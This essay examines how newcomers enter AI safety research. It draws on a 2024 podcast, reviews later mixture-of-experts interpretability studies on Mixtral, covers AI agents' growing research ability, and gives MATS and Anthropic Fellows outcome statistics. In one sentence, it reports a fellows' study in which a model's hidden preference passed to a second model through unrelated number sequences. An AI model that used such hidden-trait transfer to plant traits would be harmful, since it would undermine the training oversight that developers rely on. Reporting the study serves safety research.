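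Whether a job at a frontier lab is good for safety is a separate question. Douglas said he worked on AI because he saw it as one of the best chances of making "a wonderful future". Patel later worried that whoever controls advanced AI might use it to fix their own values in place permanently, known as value lock-in. Douglas said this concern was one of his strongest reasons for working on capabilities. He thought the leading companies of the time were extremely well-intentioned, and wanted them to publish the principles their models should follow and let everyone comment.

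That argument depends on trusting the companies. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Nanda wanted every such lab to have an excellent safety team, but he told Wiblin that people who join one should have a plan for how they will help. Someone who agrees with Bengio could accept Douglas's whole account of how to get hired and still consider it bad career advice for people who care about safety.

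### AI agents and junior work

Patel suggested that AI might mainly speed up experienced people with a lot of unwritten knowledge, and so make it harder for beginners to enter the field. Douglas replied in 2025 that Anthropic still looked for people who fix problems in public code.

AI can both help beginners and compete with them. Nanda said in July 2025 that language models were very good at lowering the barriers to entering a field. He advised beginners to have a model set them exercises on a paper and correct their answers, instead of just asking for a summary. But he also said that models were already pretty good at junior-level work, although they made mistakes, as junior people did.

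By late 2026 the competition from AI agents was much stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked how often the company's agents completed the research tasks its staff gave them. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents may not have improved quite that much, because the mix of tasks also changed. As The Rundown AI pointed out in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate.

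The agents' results varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, Douglas's first speciality at Google. Douglas's advice that newcomers learn performance engineering therefore held up fairly well, although the agents' rapid improvement on other tasks suggests that the gap may not last.

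OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was not about junior staff in particular, and people might answer differently if they had to give up real colleagues. Still, the result suggests that an extra person had become less valuable relative to extra agents.

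Newcomers might hope to make up for this with research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of that skill in *TasteVal*, using eight research problems. To separate taste from programming ability, they had a human expert or an AI model propose each experiment and interpret the result, while the same coding agent always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

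They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

This is bad news for anyone who hopes to compete with AI at designing experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and they told every participant which problem to work on. Douglas thought his own strength was finding important problems that others had neglected and then persuading people to help, and *TasteVal* didn't test either skill.

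In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. People who can tell good research from slop are therefore still useful, though Gleave's complaint about missing baselines and repeated runs suggests untrained researchers may struggle to do so.

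Douglas was more hopeful in 2025. He expected each person to gain a great deal of leverage every year, first by working alongside one AI model and later by managing whole teams of them. He thought deep technical knowledge would still matter in four years because people would need it to direct these teams. OpenAI's figures fit the first part of that forecast. By October 2026 its researchers were averaging 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, and for more than two thirds of them, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

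A newcomer can work this way too, but at a smaller scale. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few people studying at night can spend that much. Proving their ability may also become harder, since employers will have to work out how much of an impressive piece of code the applicant understood.

None of these studies measured hiring, so they can't show whether labs took on fewer beginners in 2026. Labs might still want people who learn quickly and choose problems well. But Douglas developed his judgement partly by doing difficult engineering beside experts. If agents take over more of that engineering, labs will need another way to teach judgement.

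## What happened when newcomers tried

### What listeners did with the interview

At least some listeners studied the 2024 episode closely. A year later, Patel recalled that several people had independently written blog posts and made Anki flashcards to explain concepts that he and his guests had passed over. He didn't mention anyone who had gone on to do research.

Other listeners took notes on the career advice. In *shoulto and trent on dwarkesh podcast*, the blogger sankalp sorted quotations from the episode under two headings, agency and research taste. The notes place Douglas's 10pm to 2am reading in his undergraduate years, but he did it while working at McKinsey. They also omit the speakers' names, so a reader could easily mistake Bricken's remark about becoming world-class quickly for one of Douglas's. Such mix-ups may help explain why people associate the slogan with Douglas. Another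 listener, asksathvik, copied long passages under the comment "i am mainly interested in how they got hired".

So people heard the advice and thought it worth writing down, but the notes contain nothing about projects or job applications that followed. A search found no AI safety researchers who credit the episode with a change of career or a particular piece of work. There may well be some, since people rarely publish their reasons for applying for a job.

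### The project Douglas proposed

One piece of Douglas's advice was specific enough to follow up. Late in the episode, he suggested that a listener take Mixtral, an openly released language model from the French company Mistral, and use the methods of Bricken's team to find out whether its "experts" specialise.

In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every token passes through the whole of each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative networks, the experts, in place of part of a layer. A router scores them for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The result is a weighted sum:

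y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Here x is the model's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output, and gᵢ is that expert's weight, which is zero for experts the router didn't choose. The smaller Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so each token uses only some of the model's 46.7 billion parameters. The router and the experts learn together, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

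Patel pointed out that Mistral's researchers had reported finding nothing like a chemistry or physics expert. Douglas thought they might have used the wrong categories. If all scientific papers go into one category, a biology expert and a mathematics expert will share it, and neither will stand out. He also cited a Google study of image models in which one expert clearly handled dogs. Bricken hadn't read the Mistral paper. He said images are easier to interpret than text, and that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. His team's method, dictionary learning, is meant to separate these overlapping signals into features that each have one meaning.

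Bricken joked that listeners would solve any problem mentioned on the podcast, given Patel's success with the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read ancient scrolls burnt by the volcano. Patel said that the contest showed what a 21-year-old with an old consumer graphics card could do, and that he regretted not trying it himself.

### A student's first answer

Later in 2024, a student named Poetzscher asked much the same question in *Do Experts Specialize?*, a project for a Stanford course. The project doesn't mention the podcast, and there is no evidence that the podcast inspired it. He studied small image models rather than Mixtral, and trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals.

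Each model had one mixture-of-experts layer, which sent each image to a single expert. After training, Poetzscher replaced the router with one that chose at random. If the experts had all learned the same thing, this would make no difference. He trained each version ten times and averaged the accuracy:

| Number of experts | Learned router | Random router | Estimated loss per rerouted image |
|---|---|---|---|
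| 2 | 86.77% | 83.77% | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 86.78% | 85.43% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 86.03% | 85.57% | 0.6 points |

The last column corrects for a random router sometimes picking the same expert as the learned one. With two experts this happens half the time, so the 3.0-point drop comes entirely from the other half of the images, where the drop is about 6.0 points. The experts had therefore learned somewhat different things, but even the "wrong" one got most images right.

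With two experts, the division was easy to understand. Between 93% and 97% of planes, cars, ships and trucks went to one expert, and most animals went to the other. About a third of the birds and horses went to the vehicle expert, possibly because training also rewarded equal use of the experts. Vehicles make up only 40% of the images, so an equal split requires sending some animals to the vehicle expert. With five experts, the division into familiar categories almost disappeared.

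Poetzscher suggested that routers struggle with finer distinctions. He also recognised that experts might specialise in ways people don't easily notice, and wanted someone to examine individual neurons and repeat the work on larger models and on text. That is roughly what Douglas had proposed. Poetzscher got a clear result quickly by choosing a much easier version of the problem, which is a sensible way for a beginner to start.

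### Later research on Mixtral and other models

The next study, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025), did include Mixtral. It tested both sizes of Mixtral and four models from DeepSeek and Meta on about 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word. In some pairs the word kept its meaning, and in others it changed, as when a person carries camping gear and sound carries over water. If routers respond only to the word itself, a change in its meaning shouldn't affect the routing.

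For each pair, they counted how many experts the two uses of the word had in common and corrected for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts that two choices have in common, k is the number chosen per token, and N is the total number of experts. For Mixtral, k is 2 and N is 8, so two random choices share half an expert on average. A pair of choices scores 1/3 if they share one expert and 1 if they share both.

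In all six models, the two uses shared more experts when the meaning stayed the same. A second experiment, which replaced a word such as "glorious" with either "splendid" or "notable", gave a similar result. But the differences were only hundredths on this scale. The prompts also asked the models to define the word, so meaning may affect routing less in ordinary text. The experiments were good evidence that meaning has some effect on Mixtral's routing, but they didn't show what any expert does.

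Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) came closer to an answer in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They tested twelve models, including the smaller Mixtral, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech and kinds of computer code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on only a few neurons, starting with one. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often enough to recognise the concept, while dense models did much worse. Mixtral's advantage over comparable dense models was smaller than that of models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, because the researchers reported the best result from any expert in any layer, and a model with many experts has more chances to produce a good result.

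Herbst and colleagues then had a language model write a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts. To test the descriptions, they had a language model use each one to tell passages that strongly involved the expert from passages that involved others, and it usually succeeded. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responds to the administrative geography of Iran. They concluded that experts mostly perform narrow tasks and seldom cover a whole subject such as biology.

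Douglas was therefore right to expect specialisation, although text models seem to have few experts like the dog expert. His question about Mixtral still isn't fully answered, because the descriptions covered experts in three other models. Herbst and colleagues also didn't use dictionary learning, which they thought would take too much compute to apply to every layer.

Olson and his six co-authors worked at Intel. Herbst and his co-authors were in the University of Hamburg's informatics department, and two of the three had support from the German Research Foundation. It is unclear how long each had worked in machine learning, but both groups had more support than someone studying alone at night. One student reached a first result within months of the episode. The fuller answer came from established institutions and took about two years.

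Mixtral may also have been a poor choice for a beginner. Neel Nanda now advises newcomers to use dense models where they can, because mixture-of-experts models like Mixtral need more or larger graphics chips and are awkward to study. By September 2025 he thought researchers had put too much effort into small improvements to sparse autoencoders, the networks that Bricken's team used for dictionary learning, though he still considered them useful tools. A newcomer who followed Douglas's suggestion closely could have spent months on a method that was becoming less novel.

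### Nanda's plan and the people he mentored

Nanda has turned the advice to start quickly into a plan for entering mechanistic interpretability. He tells beginners to spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics. He advises them to build a small language model, learn the main techniques and start running experiments almost at once. He thinks people from academic backgrounds often waste months reading papers before they write any code.

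Nanda advises them to spend the next two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. He tells them not to worry about originality or research taste yet, because taste develops slowly and beginners can borrow ideas from a mentor or extend a published paper. After that, they move on to longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they should drop the project unless it looks really promising.

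On this schedule, someone working full-time could begin serious research after six to eight weeks. Douglas worked 40 to 44 hours a week on nights and weekends, a pace that would cover the first 200 hours in about five weeks, but someone with ten free hours a week would need twenty weeks. Nanda also warns that the plan prepares people for independent research and often for academic labs, but most companies expect much stronger engineering skills, which take far longer to learn.

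Nanda's own stream of MATS, the training programme that Bricken recommended, provides some evidence that the approach can work. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he wrote that five of his eight scholars in an earlier cohort had started with minimal interpretability experience and were doing fantastically. He has found that people new to interpretability can often publish at a top conference after a few months in his stream. For the next round, he planned to take about 32 people for five weeks online, then about eight of them for twelve weeks in person.

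These people had passed a competitive selection, and some may have been strong programmers or researchers in other fields. They also had Nanda's help. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference even a weekly meeting made. Still, Wiblin reported that only a small minority of the people Nanda has mentored now work at major AI companies.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck. Mechanistic interpretability was tiny when he entered it, and he said that in a fast-growing field a person can very quickly become one of the most experienced. For people who arrive later, this explanation is less encouraging than hard work or agency.

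### MATS

MATS fellows work on AI safety with a mentor for about twelve weeks, and the program explicitly welcomes technical applicants without machine learning experience. It received 2,210 completed applications for its summer 2026 cohort, up from 878 three cohorts earlier (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*). In a wider analysis of its selection data, MATS (2026) reported that about 600 applicants reached the stage where mentors chose among them and about 120 received offers, for an overall admission rate of roughly 5%.

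People admitted to MATS tend to do well. The program reported in late 2026 that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that its researchers had produced more than 215 publications in four years. But if 5% of applicants get in and 75% of those go on to work in the field, only about 4% of applicants reach it by this route. This estimate is rough because it combines different cohorts and leaves out rejected applicants who try again or find another way in.

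The 75% also doesn't show how much MATS helped, because the programme chose people who already looked promising, many of whom would have kept going without it. In a survey of the summer 2023 cohort, half the scholars said they might otherwise have done independent research that summer. Thirteen percent already had a PhD and another 10% were working on one. A better test would compare what happens to the roughly 63 people on the 2026 waiting list, who came close to getting in, with what happens to those who got in.

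Publications often take longer than a summer. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows that 57 of the 75 fellows listed under the sixth cohort (76%) had published at least one paper after about two years. In the ninth cohort, 12 of 87 (14%) had done so after about six months, though some of their papers were probably still to come. About three quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, so a typical fellow gets much more than twelve weeks of support.

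Mentors matter here too. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows, which is close to the individual attention Douglas received at Google. In the 2023 survey, 61% of scholars said that at least half the programme's value came from their mentor. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reported that alumni in a later survey gave more credit to connections and a stronger résumé than to new skills. Only 123 alumni answered, and successful ones were probably more likely to respond. Still, the answers suggest that the programme works partly by showing employers the ability that participants already had.

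It is hard to predict who will do well. MATS used a standard coding test, CodeSignal, in three cohorts. A randomly chosen applicant who passed selection had a 70% to 78% chance of having scored higher than one who did not. But among those admitted, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. All the application data together explained only 8%, 26% and 34% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts.

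This suggests that, above a certain standard, programming skill doesn't separate the best new researchers from the rest. Coding ability may still help, because fellows with weak scores may have got in for being exceptional in some other way, which would hide its benefit within the group. Past publications predicted both mentors' ratings and later publications more consistently, so research experience seems to matter even in a programme open to beginners.

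### The Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic's staff

Anthropic planned the pilot of its fellowship for 10 to 15 people. By autumn 2026, Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% had published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company full-time. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page says over 80% produced papers, but that figure is for a single earlier cohort.

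Fellows don't need a PhD or machine learning experience, and some successful ones came from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. They work for four months, with about $15,000 a month for computing. In one project, fellows used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls.

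A third of a group getting jobs at a frontier lab is a remarkable result, and a few months was enough for these people to show what they could do. But Anthropic hasn't published the number of applicants, so an outsider can't estimate their chances. Mentors also propose the projects, and fellows choose among them and work out the details with their mentors. A fellow can therefore do useful work before they can find an important question alone, the skill Gleave thought took years to learn.

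According to Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff had no prior machine learning experience, and about half have PhDs. These groups may overlap a great deal, since a physicist with a doctorate can belong to both. The share with neither a PhD nor prior machine learning experience could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

The figure shows that Anthropic often hires people from outside machine learning, but not how long they took to become useful or how many work on research. Many may have spent years building software or studying another science, and Anthropic chose them because they were good at it.
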